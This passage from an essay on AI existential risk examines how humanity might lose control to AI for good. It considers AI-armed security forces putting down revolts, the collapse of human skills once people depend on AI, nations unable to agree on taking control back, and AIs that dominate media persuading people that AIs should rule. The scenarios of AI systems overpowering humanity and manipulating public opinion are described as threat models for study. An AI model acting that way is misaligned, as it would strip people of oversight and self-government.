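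Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, partly fits this picture. Jedlička notes that they expect security forces equipped with AI to keep any revolution under control. Such a system would literally overpower people. It might also be prepotent in Critch and Krueger's sense, since even a united humanity might be unable to stop it. Someone who believes that a dangerous AI must be able to overpower humanity could accept all this and apply the claim to a whole civilisation of machines instead of one superintelligence. That is a large change, because no machine in such a system need be superintelligent or seek power, so testing each model separately might never reveal the danger.

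Humanity's loss of control could be permanent even if nobody stopped people from taking it back, because they might no longer know how to live without the machines. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this mathematically, assuming that learning requires both existing ability and practice, and that people forget what they don't use. The model has two stable states, one in which people remain skilled and one in which they are dependent. When AI passes a critical level of capability, about 0.85 on the model's scale, people's skills collapse suddenly. The paper cites doctors who used AI for 12 weeks to look for growths in the bowel. Their detection rate fell by 21 per cent when the AI was taken away.

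Those doctors could presumably relearn the skill from colleagues or textbooks. A whole society would find this much harder if nobody had run a farm or a power station for three generations. It could switch off its machines without any opposition and then starve. The machines would have overpowered it only in the loose sense that it could not survive without them. The model also suggests that a modest amount of practice would protect against this, since people keep most of their ability if they do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI.

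Disagreement could have the same effect as lost skills. Every country might want to take back control from its AIs but refuse to go first, because the others would overtake it. This resembles Critch and Krueger's extinctive AI. Some people would probably try to stop it, but they would lose to other people who wanted to keep the machines running. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the damage itself prevents recovery, and the AI systems may be destroyed along with everything else.

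People might also never want control back. The commenter who objected to the example of the kings added that some aristocrats gave up privileges because writers such as Voltaire had convinced them. AIs that produced most of the world's books and films might convince people that AIs should rule. If the AIs could also have put down a revolt, this case shows only that they never had to use that ability, not that it was unnecessary. If they could not have, people could still take back control if they changed their minds, so it is harder to call their loss permanent.

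An irreversible loss of control involves overpowering humanity if armed machines would defeat anyone who tried to reverse the handover, but not if the obstacle is lost skill, ruined infrastructure or the inability of governments to agree. The loss must be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. A global catastrophe in Sotala's sense requires only ten million deaths or more, and that many people could die in a few years of poverty after losing their incomes, even if the survivors later voted to take everything back and succeeded.
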